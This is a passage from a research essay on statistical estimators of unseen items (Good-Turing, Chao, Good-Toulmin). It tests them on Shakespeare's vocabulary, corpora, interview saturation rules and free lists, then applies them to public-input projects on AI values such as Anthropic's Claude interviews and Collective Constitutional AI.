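|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 times | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 times | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 times | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 times | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Endless | 35,554 | No limit |

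The last row has no upper limit because the counts can't rule out any number of extremely rare words, as with concerns. Efron and Thisted conclude that without an assumed curve, the counts add very little information beyond ten times the original corpus.

All of these figures assume that the new works resemble the old ones. Efron and Thisted warn that their forecast would not hold if the new works were business letters. Even among Shakespeare's known works, later tests of this kind showed that the plays were consistent with one another but the poems were not very consistent with the plays. So the 35,000 are words he might have used if he had kept writing in the same way, which is a narrower set than the words he knew.

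### A poem of 429 words

In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor found a nine-stanza poem in a bound volume that credited it to Shakespeare. Thisted and Efron used it to try out their method, and *Statistics [02]: Shakespear’s New Poem* (2021) reproduces their tables. The poem has 429 words, so only the first term of the Good-Toulmin formula matters:

14,376 × 429/884,647 ≈ 7 new words

The poem contains nine words that appear nowhere else in Shakespeare. This is close to the forecast, but the sample was too small for a demanding test. If the true average for such a poem is seven, any number from 2 to 12 is unremarkable, and nine or more should turn up about a quarter of the time. Nine words would also have been consistent with a forecast of 5 or 15.

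The poem may not have tested the forecast, since Shakespeare may not have written it. Time magazine reported then that scholars were already arguing over whether he had. Edward Tayler of Columbia University dismissed the poem as "second-rate, hack work" and said it was not by Shakespeare.

Thisted and Efron also tested seven other Elizabethan poems, adjusting each forecast for the number of rare words in the poem. For four poems attributed to Shakespeare, they expected 7.1, 4.0, 7.9 and 8.2 new words and found 7, 1, 14 and 7. Of the three poems by other writers, only John Donne's was far from its forecast, with 17 new words against an expected 8.1. Christopher Marlowe's had 10 against 10.1, and Ben Jonson's had 8 against 7.1. The number of new words is therefore poor evidence of who wrote a poem. The four Shakespeare poems together are a more useful check on the forecast than Taylor's discovery.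 They contain 29 new words against an expected 27, although the individual poems vary a good deal.

The counts depend on editors too. Sams and Matthews, in *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, found that the Oxford edition of Taylor's poem has ten new words instead of nine. They also object that Thisted and Efron treated "pass'd" as "passed" and so counted it among the words Shakespeare used three times instead of those he used 45 times. The essay is an unfinished draft that Matthews later said contained major errors, but these are simple points about counting, and similar problems arise in coding interviews.

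### Word pairs in the news

The Good-Turing estimator has had a much larger test. Kenneth Church and William Gale, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked on estimating the probabilities of word pairs. They explain in *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal* that programs for recognising speech or printed characters use these probabilities to choose between readings that otherwise seem equally likely. Most possible pairs never occur even in a very large sample, so the programs need estimates for unseen pairs too.

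In a fuller account published in 1991, Church and Gale counted the word pairs in half of a 44-million-word collection of Associated Press newswire, then looked for the same pairs in the other half. Good-Turing also predicts how often items already seen will recur. If fr is the number of pairs that occurred r times, each of those pairs should occur (r + 1) × f(r+1)/fr times, on average, in a new sample of the same size.

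| Occurrences in the first half | Predicted average in the second half | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 4.22 | 4.21 |

The estimator also correctly predicted that new pairs would take up about 9% of the second half. Conditions were nearly ideal, with about two million singletons and both halves taken from one news agency in one year. The result confirms that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but an estimate from thirty singletons would be far less precise.

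#### A constant discount

Pairs that occurred two to five times in the first half occurred, on average, about 0.75 fewer times in the second. The Pitman-Yor process makes the same kind of correction through its discount and, like texts, produces a long tail of rare items. The curve Efron and Thisted fitted to Shakespeare's words follows the same kind of power law as the Pitman-Yor process, with an exponent of about 0.4.

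In 2006 the computer scientist Yee Whye Teh built a language model out of Pitman-Yor processes. It predicted each word from the few words before it. When those words had rarely appeared together, it relied more on what usually follows a shorter sequence. Teh showed that interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing, among the best methods of the time for models based on word counts, approximates his model. The Pitman-Yor model predicted unseen text better than interpolated Kneser-Ney and about as well as an improved version of that method.

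Neural networks have long since replaced such models. The older models' success is still good evidence that a constant discount suits word frequencies, but their task was to predict one word at a time. A model can do that well and still be far off in estimating how many words remain unseen after another ten million words of text.

### Forecasting the growth of a vocabulary

Linguists have tested those longer forecasts. Evert and Baroni (2005), in *Testing the extrapolation quality of word frequency models*, fitted several models to the first part of a collection of texts and compared their forecasts with the rest. The largest balanced collection was the British National Corpus, with about 97 million words of written and spoken English. Every model fitted to its first quarter substantially underestimated how many different words the whole corpus would contain.

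Chance can't explain the shortfall. With samples of many millions of words, even the models' 99.9% confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, and the true curve lay well outside them. The order of the texts partly explains the error. The compilers had put most of the spoken English at the end, and a burst of new words appeared there, which no model fitted to written English could have predicted. The forecasts were better for a German newspaper, perhaps because it mixed articles on different subjects throughout.

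Estimates from small samples could be badly wrong. From the first 10,000 words of another British collection, one model predicted that written British English has fewer than 10,000 different word forms. The full collection, about a million words long, contained 44,485. A simpler model that assumes an endless vocabulary predicted this collection's vocabulary size almost perfectly, but it was less accurate elsewhere, and Evert and Baroni call the result a "freak accident".

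Two years later, Baroni and Evert ran a stricter test in *Words and Echoes* (2007). They took twenty samples from each of three collections: the British National Corpus, German web pages and an Italian newspaper. They fitted three models to a million words from each sample and used them to forecast the number of different words in up to three million words of separate text.

The endless-vocabulary model did best, with a typical error well below 10% at three million words. The other two models, which estimate a finite total, were off by more than 15% in the worst case and usually forecast too low. All three did worse at predicting the number of singletons, often missing by more than 20%. The models that fitted the original million words most closely also tended to make the worst forecasts.

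### Why clustering hides what is missing

Baroni and Evert blame much of the error on the way rare words cluster by topic. For example, "chondritic", a term used of meteorites, occurs four times in the British National Corpus, all in one scientific document. A count of occurrences puts it among the words seen four times. But the corpus would not contain it if the compilers had left out that document, so an estimate of how many words are missing should treat it as a word seen once.

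Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, and each of 300 specialised words has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any given document. Each word is used four times in any document that contains it. On average, about 110 of the words will appear in no document, 110 in one and 55 in two. If we count occurrences, none of the 300 is a singleton or a doubleton, because every word that appears does so at least four times. Good-Turing and Chao1 would then give no indication of the 110 missing words. If we count documents instead, Chao2 estimates 110²/(2 × 55), or 110, which is correct.

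A tally of mentions in interviews has the same flaw, so it makes the estimates of both the missing mass and the total too low.

To measure the effect, Baroni and Evert shuffled the words of the British samples into random order, which destroys the clusters. The forecasts of the two finite models improved greatly, while those of the endless-vocabulary model got worse. That model had probably done well earlier because two errors cancelled out, with clustering lowering its forecasts and the assumption of an endless vocabulary raising them. The Pitman-Yor process has the same kind of tail as that model, so its forecasts from a tally of mentions could also be accurate only because these errors cancel out.

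Their remedy is to count each content word at most once per document and treat repeats as "echoes". This improved the forecasts and compared favourably with a more complicated correction. The method resembles incidence counts, which count each concern once per person.

Counting this way removes repetition within a document, but documents can still resemble one another. For example, the spoken part of the British National Corpus consists of many separate conversations and speeches that share a vocabulary the written part lacks.

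### Stories that survive in one manuscript

Historians of literature have used Chao1 to estimate how many medieval stories have disappeared. In *Forgotten books* (2022), Mike Kestemont and colleagues studied chivalric and heroic tales, such as romances about King Arthur, in Dutch, English, French, German, Icelandic and Irish. They treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting of it. A story that survives in one manuscript is a singleton, and one with no surviving manuscripts is unseen.

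Researchers counted 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts and estimated that there had once been about 1,170 works, so about 68% survive. The share ranged from under 40% for English to about 80% for Irish. These shares, like others based on Chao1, are best read as maximums.

Kestemont and colleagues also estimated that only about 9% of the manuscripts survive, which is broadly in line with what book historians had worked out from medieval library catalogues. The catalogues are a useful check because they include books that have since been lost. They check the number of works only indirectly, because the researchers reached the manuscript figure by calculating how many manuscripts someone would need to examine to find every work in the Chao1 total. The catalogues can't confirm that total, and nobody has a complete list of medieval romances to compare with it.

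The losses were not independent either. A fire in one library could destroy every copy of a story that had circulated only locally, and that story would not appear among the singletons. Similarly, concerns held only in a community that a project never reached would be missing from its data.

### Two recent tests

Ma and Yang tested their likelihood method, which looks for the mixture of probabilities that best explains the counts, on Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. In each of 50 trials, they picked 60 sonnets at random and forecast how many new words they would find in further samples from the other 94. On average, their forecasts were more accurate than those from the Good-Toulmin formula, two smoothed versions of it, and an older likelihood method, particularly when the further sample was at least as large as the first.

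Ma and Yang gave their method a vocabulary size of 66,534, which is the 31,534 words Shakespeare used plus Efron and Thisted's 35,000. A project collecting concerns would have no such figure. Having the figure may not have helped much, though, because a theorem in the same paper implies that once the assumed total is large enough, raising it further only adds words with no chance of appearing. Ma and Yang also have a version that sets the total automatically, but they didn't report testing it on the sonnets. Because only 94 sonnets were left to forecast, the test went no further than about 1.6 times the original sample.

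Vipulanandan and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons in 2026, with 108 experiments on Shakespeare's works and another 108 on word frequencies from Google's collection of texts. They scored each method by combining its average error with how much the error varied, and reported how often one method beat another. Their adjusted version of Good-Toulmin forecast new words best, and its advantage was clearest on the Google data, which has more rare words. For the missing mass, their adjusted Good-Turing estimate beat the ordinary one more often than not on Shakespeare and also outperformed Good-Turing estimators on the Google data.

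A method can win often but only by small margins. The adjustment moves a forecast towards half the number of further draws, but only slightly with the paper's settings. In a project with 1,000 mentions of 200 concerns, of which 100 came up once, 25 twice and about 12 three times, Good-Toulmin forecasts 9.8 new concerns in the next 100 mentions, and the adjustment raises this to 10.1. In the paper's simulations, the adjusted forecast, Good-Toulmin and its smoothed version differed little. The gains over Chao1, ACE and the jackknife were large, but Chao1 and ACE, at least, estimate the total number of concerns, so they were bound to overshoot when used to forecast a short stretch of further sampling.

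The forecasts covered only 3% to 10% more words than the sample, a range in which Good-Toulmin is already reliable. The experiments also drew words one at a time at random, which removes the clustering that caused Baroni and Evert so much trouble. Ma and Yang's trials were a little more realistic because each began with whole sonnets. Neither test shows how well the new methods would work on whole interviews in which each person keeps returning to the same few worries.

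## How the estimates have fared with interviews, lists and ideas

Researchers who interview people seldom use unseen-species estimators. They usually aim for *saturation*, the point at which further interviews yield no new codes or themes. A code is a label for an idea in a transcript, so it is the equivalent of a concern. *Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four meanings of the word, including one about whether a theory needs further development. The studies below use it to mean that a list has stopped, or nearly stopped, growing.

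### Where the figure of twelve interviews comes from

In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), Guest, Bunce and Johnson studied 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, most of them sex workers. The interviewers asked how women discuss sex and how honestly they answer surveys about it. The researchers coded the transcripts six at a time and recorded when each code first appeared.

| Interviews | New codes | Codes so far |
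|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (Ghana) | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 (Ghana) | 20 | 100 |
| 13–30 (Ghana) | 9 | 109 |
| 31–60 (Nigeria) | 5 | 114 |

Twelve interviews therefore produced 92% of the codes from Ghana and 88% of all 114 codes. Like Griffin and Hauser's 90%, these percentages are shares of what the same study found, not of everything the women could have said.

The rate of new codes is better evidence. The last six interviews in Ghana added two codes, and the thirty in Nigeria added five, or about one for every six interviews. New ideas had become rare even in another country, though this may be partly because the existing codes grew broader. For example, the code "religion" first covered only a religious duty to tell the truth. After reading the first Nigerian transcripts, the analysts widened it to include good and bad effects of religion on honesty, where a stricter coder might have added a new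 code.

Of the 36 codes that the analysts applied most often, 34 appeared in the first six interviews. This is unsurprising, because an idea that half of all women raise has a 98% chance of coming up in six interviews. Of the 39 least common codes, only 62% had appeared after six interviews and 82% after twelve. Guest, Bunce and Johnson say that twelve interviews should be enough for shared views in a fairly uniform group, and they warn against using their result to justify "quick and dirty" research.

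Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, looked for the same pattern in five studies of patients and doctors, with 30 to 70 online interviews each. The studies reached 90% of their codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but in every study the last new code appeared in the final tenth of the interviews. Almost any study with a few singletons will find its last new code that late, whether it has 30 interviews or 3,000. If the interviews are in random order, a singleton is equally likely to come from any of them, so the last of ten singletons appears, on average, more than 90% of the way through.

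### Rules for when to stop

Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a rule that researchers can apply while still interviewing. The researchers count the themes in a base of, say, four interviews. They count the new themes in each overlapping pair of later interviews, divide by the number of themes in the base, and stop when the result is 5% or less.

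In their example, the base has 37 themes, and the next four interviews add 4, 3, 1 and 0. Overlapping pairs of these interviews add 7, 4 and 1 themes, or 19%, 11% and 3% of the base, so the researcher stops after eight interviews. Researchers now use this rule on very small samples. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian care homes, the number of new codes fell from 22 for the first family carer to none by the fifth.

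The rule measures how fast the list is growing compared with its early size, not how much is missing, so a project that follows it can stop while every interview is still adding needs. Suppose each interview about coolers and picnic baskets had yielded exactly the average number of new needs that Griffin and Hauser's fitted curve implies. The first four interviews would have given about 110 needs, and under the rule the study would have stopped after eighteen interviews. The list would then have held 82% of the estimated 245 needs, and the next interview would have added two more.

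Guest, Namey and Chen tested the rule on three sets of 40, 48 and 60 interviews by drawing 10,000 random samples from each. Using pairs of interviews and the 5% threshold, a researcher would typically have stopped after eight to eleven interviews. Before the final pair, the list would have held 78% or 79% of the codes from the first two sets, but only 62% to 64% of those from the third, which combined women from Kenya and South Africa. Requiring three interviews in a row with nothing new raised these shares to about 90%, 89% and 76%.

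Those figures are again shares of the codes in the full set of interviews. The samples could also include the same transcript twice, and because a second copy never adds a theme, this makes the rule stop earlier than it would if every transcript came from a different person.

#### Three empty interviews in a row

A popular alternative is the "10 + 3" rule, which Francis and colleagues published in 2010. The researcher conducts at least ten interviews and stops once three in a row bring nothing new. In *Overcoming Challenges in Implementing Condition Monitoring Services*, for example, the last three of thirteen expert interviews produced no new themes.

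Three interviews in a row that raise no new concerns are weak evidence that new concerns have run out. If a new concern comes up once every two interviews on average, and at random, any given three interviews in a row will all be empty 22% of the time. A researcher who checks after every interview gets many chances to see such a run. Even if new concerns kept arriving at that rate forever, the first run of three empty interviews would be complete after about nine interviews on average.

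Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025), in *Big Meaning*, found false endings of this kind in Malaysian news articles about refugees. Three people coded 18 randomly chosen articles and 34 shorter ones that, judging by a language model's codes, contained many different ideas. The researchers counted a code only when it appeared for the third time. The random articles satisfied the "10 + 3" rule once and the shorter ones several times, but many new codes followed each time. When the researchers counted every code, including those that appeared once, both lists were still growing at the end. They doubt that two or three times as many articles would have exhausted the codes.

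#### A plateau that the counting creates

Many studies of saturation look only at frequent codes. After they finish coding, the researchers pick out the codes that came up, for example, at least three times and check when each one first appeared. Flanders and colleagues show that this method produces a plateau even when the full list of codes is growing steadily.

If each person interviewed raises one new concern and the next two people repeat it, twelve interviews produce twelve concerns, and the list is still growing as fast as ever. Ten of them, those first raised in interviews 1 to 10, have come up three times. A researcher who counts only these frequent concerns would find one new one in each of the first ten interviews and none in the last two, because the concerns from interviews 11 and 12 haven't yet been repeated twice. After twenty interviews, the apparent plateau would cover interviews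 19 and 20 instead.

If a concern had to come up four times to count as frequent, the last three interviews would never appear to add a frequent concern, and the study would satisfy the "10 + 3" rule however many concerns were still missing. The plateau disappears if the researcher counts each concern at its third mention rather than its first. In the example, each interview from the third to the twelfth then adds one frequent concern.

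When Flanders and colleagues looked back at their own data in this way, both sets of articles seemed saturated. The random articles levelled off at 9 frequent codes and the richer ones at 22, although the two sets were about the same length and covered the same subject. Only the broad themes that the coders built from their codes levelled off convincingly.

### Lists of fruits, fears and things mothers do

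Free lists are closer to what unseen-species estimators need. A researcher asks people to name everything they can think of on a topic, and records who named what. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) collected 28 sets of such lists on 18 topics, from 1,147 interviews in all.

The researchers estimated the total number of items for each topic in two ways. One was a regression that predicts how many new items each successive person will add, then sums those predictions over an unlimited number of people. The other was a capture-recapture model, which uses the overlap between people's lists and allows some items to be more popular than others. For many topics, the best-fitting version of this model was Chao's lower bound.

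| Topic | People | Items named | Regression total | Capture-recapture total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 33 | 62 | 53 | 73 |
| Holidays, first group | 24 | 62 | 57 | 100 |
| Holidays, second group | 23 | 90 | 263 | 200 |
| Features of a good team, first group | 36 | 136 | 297 | 1,615 |
| Features of a good team, second group | 31 | 135 | 289 | 607 |
| Scary things | 99 | 453 | 662 | 1,213 |
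| Things mothers do, on paper | 53 | 337 | 488 | 738 |
| Things mothers do, face to face | 50 | 560 | 951 | 1,631 |

Two of the regression totals are certainly too low, because people had already named more fruits and more holidays than those totals. The capture-recapture totals are at least possible. Weller and colleagues stress that the figure of 73 describes how many fruits people like those interviewed would name, not how many fruits exist in the world.

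The estimates work much better on a bounded topic such as fruits than on an open one. The 33 people who listed fruits named 85% of the estimated total, leaving little to extrapolate. The two groups who described a good team named almost the same number of features, but their capture-recapture totals differ by a factor of 2.7. In both cases the best-fitting model assumed a gamma distribution, which Weller and colleagues found raised both the estimates and their standard errors about tenfold.

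The number of answers also varied with how people were asked. Fifty people who talked to an interviewer named 560 things that mothers do, more than the total that regression estimated for the 53 people who wrote their answers on paper. "Scary things" is probably the topic most like concerns about AI. More than 60% of people named death, and the same was true of heights and the dark. People named many other fears less often.

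#### Shorter answers look complete sooner

Weller and colleagues defined saturation as the point at which the next person is expected to add less than one new item. The median topic needed 75 people to reach it, with a range of 15 to 194. When they kept only the first three items on each person's list, the median fell to 16. For fabrics, the number needed fell from 75 to 4, probably because almost everybody thinks of cotton, polyester, silk and wool.

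Researchers who ask for short answers can therefore reach saturation quickly while learning much less. Ten full lists of scary things contained 102 different items, while ten lists cut to three items each contained 18.

Because most topics never reached saturation, Weller and colleagues recommend aiming for the *salient* items, which they define as items that at least four of the first twenty people named. Ten people with full lists were enough to find at least 95% of these on 26 of the 28 topics. The definition almost guarantees that result, because an item named by four of twenty people has a 96% chance of being named by at least one of a random ten of them. The comparison with short lists is more informative, since ten people limited to three items each found only 53% of the salient ones. These findings cover only salient items, so they don't help a project that is looking for rare concerns.

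### Models of survey answers and focus groups

Weller and colleagues also describe a study by Tran and colleagues that applied a model from ecology to themes in answers to open-ended questions in a large survey. Tran and colleagues forecast that once more than 50 people had answered, each further person would add less than one new theme. They assumed that themes come up independently and checked such predictions on simulated data, which is a weaker test than collecting answers from new people. Even at less than one new theme per person, the next hundred people could still add dozens, so the list may be far from finished.

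*Quantifying Thematic Saturation in Qualitative Data Analysis* (Lowe, Norris and colleagues, 2018) tested a statistical model of saturation on data from two research projects. The model's estimates were consistent between the projects and as each project went on, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

Lowe and colleagues concluded that a study may never reach complete saturation and suggested aiming for a chosen share of the items instead. According to Weller and colleagues, Lowe's model requires 36 people to find 90% of the items when the share of people who raise an item averages one in five. If exactly one person in five raised each item, eleven people would be enough. The other 25 are needed because some items are rarer than average. Griffin and Hauser's formula also gives 36 if the chance that a person raises an item follows a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 4, which also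 averages one in five.

Van Rijnsoever's simulations in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* (2017) also showed that the number of interviews needed to observe every code depended more on the average chance of observing a code than on the number of codes. He recommends choosing each interviewee to supply at least one new code, which he found much more efficient than choosing at random. But this produces fewer repeated codes, so projects that do it can't apply the usual estimators to their counts.

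### Tests with a known or partly known total

Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, contains classes of things that other people have counted. Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, treated Wikidata's edit history as a series of monthly samples. An item counted as seen in a given month if an edit that month involved it. They estimated the sizes of eight classes and compared the estimates with outside figures.

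The table shows the simplest estimate, which is the number of items seen divided by the Good-Turing coverage. The values are approximate because they come from the published gaps between the estimates and the counts over the last few months.

| Class | Outside figure | In Wikidata | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game consoles | 184 | 144 | 150 |
| Volcanoes | 1,500 | 1,273 | 1,370 |
| Skyscrapers | 4,669 | 4,222 | 4,700 |
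| Hospitals | 12,090 | 10,215 | 11,000 |
| Mountains | 1,000,809 | 444,222 | 590,000 |
| Czech municipalities | 6,258 | 6,256 | 6,257 |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 93 | 63 | 64 |
| Paintings by Van Gogh | 864 | 848 | 850 |

Five of the eight estimates are within about 10% of the outside figure, but the plain count was already that close for skyscrapers, municipalities and paintings. The other two successes, volcanoes and hospitals, are less certain because their outside figures may not cover the same things as the Wikidata classes. Luggen and colleagues took the volcano figure from a page about active volcanoes and the hospital figure from the World Health Organization's European office.

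The estimate failed most clearly for cathedrals, adding only one to the count when almost a third were missing. Volunteers kept editing the same 63 entries, and their edits gave no sign of cathedrals that had not been entered or had been filed under another class. Bulk uploads, by contrast, inflated the estimates by adding many new items at once, as streakers do in crowdsourcing. Chao and Lee's estimator put the number of consoles at more than 250.

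#### Software defects, requirements and usability problems

Software engineers can plant a known number of defects in a program or document and ask several reviewers to look for them separately. They can then estimate the total from the overlap between the reviewers' lists and compare that estimate with the number planted. As with simulated species, though, the designer decides how hard the defects are to find.

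*Completeness Concerns in Requirements Engineering* uses capture-recapture to estimate how many requirements, the things that clients and users need a program to do, remain undiscovered after elicitation. It builds on the earlier use of statistical models to predict numbers of defects, which it describes as successful. This is one of the closest parallels to counting unelicited concerns, but the estimates are much harder to check than those for defects, because clients can't supply a complete list of requirements and new ones keep arising during a project.

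An estimate based on the overlap between only two lists can be far off. In Weller and colleagues' data, the first two people's lists of fruits gave an estimated total of 45, but all 33 people together named 62 different fruits.

Usability researchers ask how many people must try out a product to reveal most of its problems. Guest, Bunce and Johnson cite Nielsen and Landauer's 1993 model, based on six projects, in which six evaluators uncover 80% of the major problems and twelve uncover about 90%. If every problem were equally easy to find and six evaluators found 80%, twelve would find 96%. The lower figure of 90% suggests that some problems are much harder to find than others.

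Small tests can also make problems seem easier to find than they are, because the average detection rate leaves out problems nobody found. Under Griffin and Hauser's curve, two interviews would yield about 69 needs, and each customer would have voiced 57% of them on average. Someone who took 57% as the chance of hearing any need would expect five interviews to reveal 98% of all needs, but the curve gives 51%. About 59 of the 69 needs would be singletons, each voiced by only one of the two customers, which is a sign that 57% is too high. A Good-Turing adjustment uses these singletons to lower the estimated rate.

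### What people's answers can confirm

Nobody knows the true number of scary things, customer needs or product ideas of the kind that Kornish and Ulrich collected, so no study of interviews, surveys or free lists described here has confirmed an estimated total. The Wikidata classes have totals from outside sources, but nobody asked the volunteers what they thought.

Forecasts are easier to check, and the counts that Weller and colleagues published allow a rough test. For each of their 13 sets with more than 40 people, they give the number of different items after 10 people, after 20 and at the end. The first two numbers can be used to forecast the third in two simple ways. One assumes that each doubling of the number of people adds the same number of items, as in the logarithmic series, and the other assumes that it multiplies the number of items by the same factor, as in a power law.

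The final number fell between the two forecasts in seven of the thirteen sets and above both in the other six. Three of the six misses were small or moderate and came from forecasts over about one doubling of the sample: 141 flowers against a higher forecast of 140, 510 industries against 502, and 299 cultural industries against 266. Estimators that use the singletons might have done better, and some of the error may come from the order in which people appear in the data.

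The longest forecast, for scary things, was also one of the worst. The first ten people named 102 scary things and the first twenty named 153, which gives forecasts of 271 and 390 for all 99 people. The actual total was 453. People's own answers thus give some support to short forecasts, but on the topic most like human concerns, even the higher forecast was 63 too low.

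## What existing projects on values for AI allow one to estimate

Few projects on AI publish the numbers of singletons and doubletons that the estimators need, but five show what can be estimated from the data they do publish. Two were already mentioned, Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users and the 1,500 written answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. Before the Claude user interviews, Anthropic (2025) tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic (2026) reported a survey of 51,993 Americans, the first round of its Public Record. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals.

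| Data | Who could answer | Saw others' answers | Coding | Published counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,508 interviews | Anyone with a Claude account | No | AI classifiers, broad categories | Down to about 2% of people | Not from these tables |
| 1,500 written answers | English-speaking crowdworkers | No | 51 fixed values | Every value | Yes, for broad values |
| 1,250 interviews | Crowdworkers with another main job | No | AI-built themes | Some themes, and all transcripts | Yes, after recoding |
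| 51,993 survey responses | US residents aged 16 and over | No, but chose from a fixed list | None | Shares choosing listed items | None |
| 1,127 statements | US adults familiar with generative AI | Yes | Merged by hand | Statements and votes | Very rough at best |

### An estimate from 1,500 written answers

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale took their answers from PRISM, a survey of crowdworkers in 75 countries. One researcher coded them all, and the published table shows how many people mentioned each value. Respondents mentioned 42 of the 51 values, with 4,702 mentions in total. Authority, moderation, honouring elders and wealth each came from one person. Self-discipline, loyalty, collaboration and spiritual life each came from two.

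Four values were mentioned by only one person each, and four by exactly two. From these counts, Good-Turing predicts one new value for every 375 further people, and Chao2 estimates that two values are missing, with a 95% interval from 0 to 14. No more than nine can be missing, because only nine values on the fixed list went unmentioned. Ecologists rarely have such an upper limit. The true number may be lower still, since there may be listed values, such as "world beauty", that nobody wants a chatbot to provide.

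The table also separates people who wanted a value from people who wanted its opposite, so we can repeat the estimate under a stricter rule that counts these as two concerns and excludes mixed or unclear answers.

| | Same concern | Two concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 42 | 59 |
| Raised by one person | 4 | 10 |
| Raised by two people | 4 | 4 |
| Missing, by Chao2 | 2 | 12 or 13 |
| Most that could be missing | 9 | 43 |
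| Further people per new concern | 375 | 150 |

The stricter rule makes the estimate six times as large from the same answers. Even under the first rule, the estimate would have doubled to about four if the coder had rejected just one of the eight mentions behind the doubletons. This is quite possible, because two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49).

A bigger limitation is that the list groups rare concerns under common values. One respondent wanted the AI to use "Gen Z lingo", which the researchers discuss under customisation, a value with 203 mentions. Another mentioned Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, a worry that falls under a safety category with 329 mentions. Of the 729 people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted cited sources, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted facts that people don't like to hear. Requests for brevity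 or a particular style of language had no code of their own. The estimate of one new value per 375 people therefore applies to very broad labels, and new specific concerns could appear far more often.

The question also created some of the repeats. It suggested that people might want different behaviour for professional help and for storytelling, and many respondents then asked for this difference.

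A better estimate would require recoding the answers without a fixed list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tried this with a language model that read the answers in sequence and kept its own codebook. The codes were useful at first, but they became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew, and the model rarely corrected them. Researchers who use a model for this would need to supervise it more closely.

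### Interviews whose rare answers are unpublished

The interviews with Claude users could support a much better estimate. Each person talked alone with the AI interviewer, which asked a set list of questions before following up, and all the interviews took place within a week. A concern with a one-in-10,000 chance of coming up in an interview should come up about eight times in the roughly 80,000 interviews.

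Anthropic assigned each person's hopes to a single main category, so its published counts omit any second hope. An interview could count towards several concerns, and people raised 2.3 on average. The article names 19 concerns, and their percentages add up to about 2.15 per person. If the average covers everybody, the remaining 0.15 amounts to roughly 12,000 mentions of concerns that the article doesn't name, though rounding in the published figures means the total could be between 6,000 and 19,000. The published results don't show whether those mentions cover a handful of further concerns or thousands.

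The counts also depend on which part of the interview the classifiers used. Based on answers to the question about concerns, 26.7% of people worried about unreliability. Counting any substantive mention in the interview raised this to 37%, or about 8,000 more people.

Anthropic also published many quotations, but Claude chose them to be representative, so they aren't a random sample. A short table of incidence counts, coded without a fixed list, would be enough for an estimate and should pose little risk to privacy because it would contain no quotations or personal details. The estimate would still apply only to active Claude users who accepted the invitation.

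Anthropic released the transcripts of its earlier interviews with 1,250 professionals, so researchers could make their own table from them. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes and dealt with AI at work. Anthropic gave the interviewer different goals for the 1,000 general workers, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists, so each group needs its own estimate. Interviews with the two smaller groups would miss many rare concerns. A concern that 1% of scientists would raise has a 72% chance of appearing in 125 interviews, and one that 0.1% would raise has a 12% chance.

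### Choosing worries from a list

For the Public Record, the polling company YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms and asked how much each one worried them. Each harm worried at least a quarter of respondents to some degree. The list therefore has no singletons, and the Good-Turing and Chao2 estimates of missing concerns would both be zero. This is a result of the questionnaire's design, because respondents could not add harms to the list.

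The survey is more useful for showing how many people hold a worry that they might not volunteer. When asked, 54% of respondents who used AI at work every day said they were worried about job loss. In the interviews with Claude users, only about 25% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy. The groups and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people with this worry don't bring it up. Several participants may therefore share a concern that only one of them raised.

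### Statements that others can vote on

Huang and colleagues collected rules from the public on a modified version of Polis and used them to train a language model. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before they could write their own. The instructions then invited them to add a rule if they thought a good one was missing, which discouraged repeats.

Participants wrote 1,127 statements, and moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions. The paper doesn't report how many of the 852 removed statements were duplicates, and the estimate depends on that number. Suppose the remaining 275 were all different. If every removed statement was a duplicate, the formula for equally likely ideas gives a total of about 280, so the list would be almost complete. If none was, there were no repeats, and the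 formula gives no finite total.

The removed statements may still be informative. Participants cast 34 votes on average, so if Polis chose statements at random, someone who joined near the end would have seen only about one in eight of the 275. That person could easily have repeated a statement they hadn't seen, and Huang and colleagues say that some people probably did submit similar ideas for this reason. The earliest participants saw every statement, so the lack of repeats among them means little.

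The team has released anonymised data. To make even a rough estimate from them, a coder would need every submitted statement, with its author, submission time and the reason for any removal. The coder would also have to exclude the 21 statements the researchers wrote as examples. Several of these, including one against torture, slavery or cruelty, reappear in the final set of rules, the Public constitution.

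The length of that constitution doesn't indicate how many concerns the public has, because the researchers chose it to match the constitution Anthropic already used. They ranked statements by how widely different opinion groups agreed with them, then took the top ones until they had 95 ideas. Moderators had also removed some requests that this kind of training couldn't satisfy, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

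In 2025, OpenAI also collected public input. It asked about a thousand people to rank alternative answers to set prompts and explain their choices, then compared the results with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. An estimate would have to use the written explanations, because rankings can't reveal a concern that none of the prompts touches on. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that worked on the Public constitution, runs the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys that include open questions. An estimate could use the answers that people wrote before seeing anyone else's. For either project, a table showing which person raised which concern would be enough to make the estimate.

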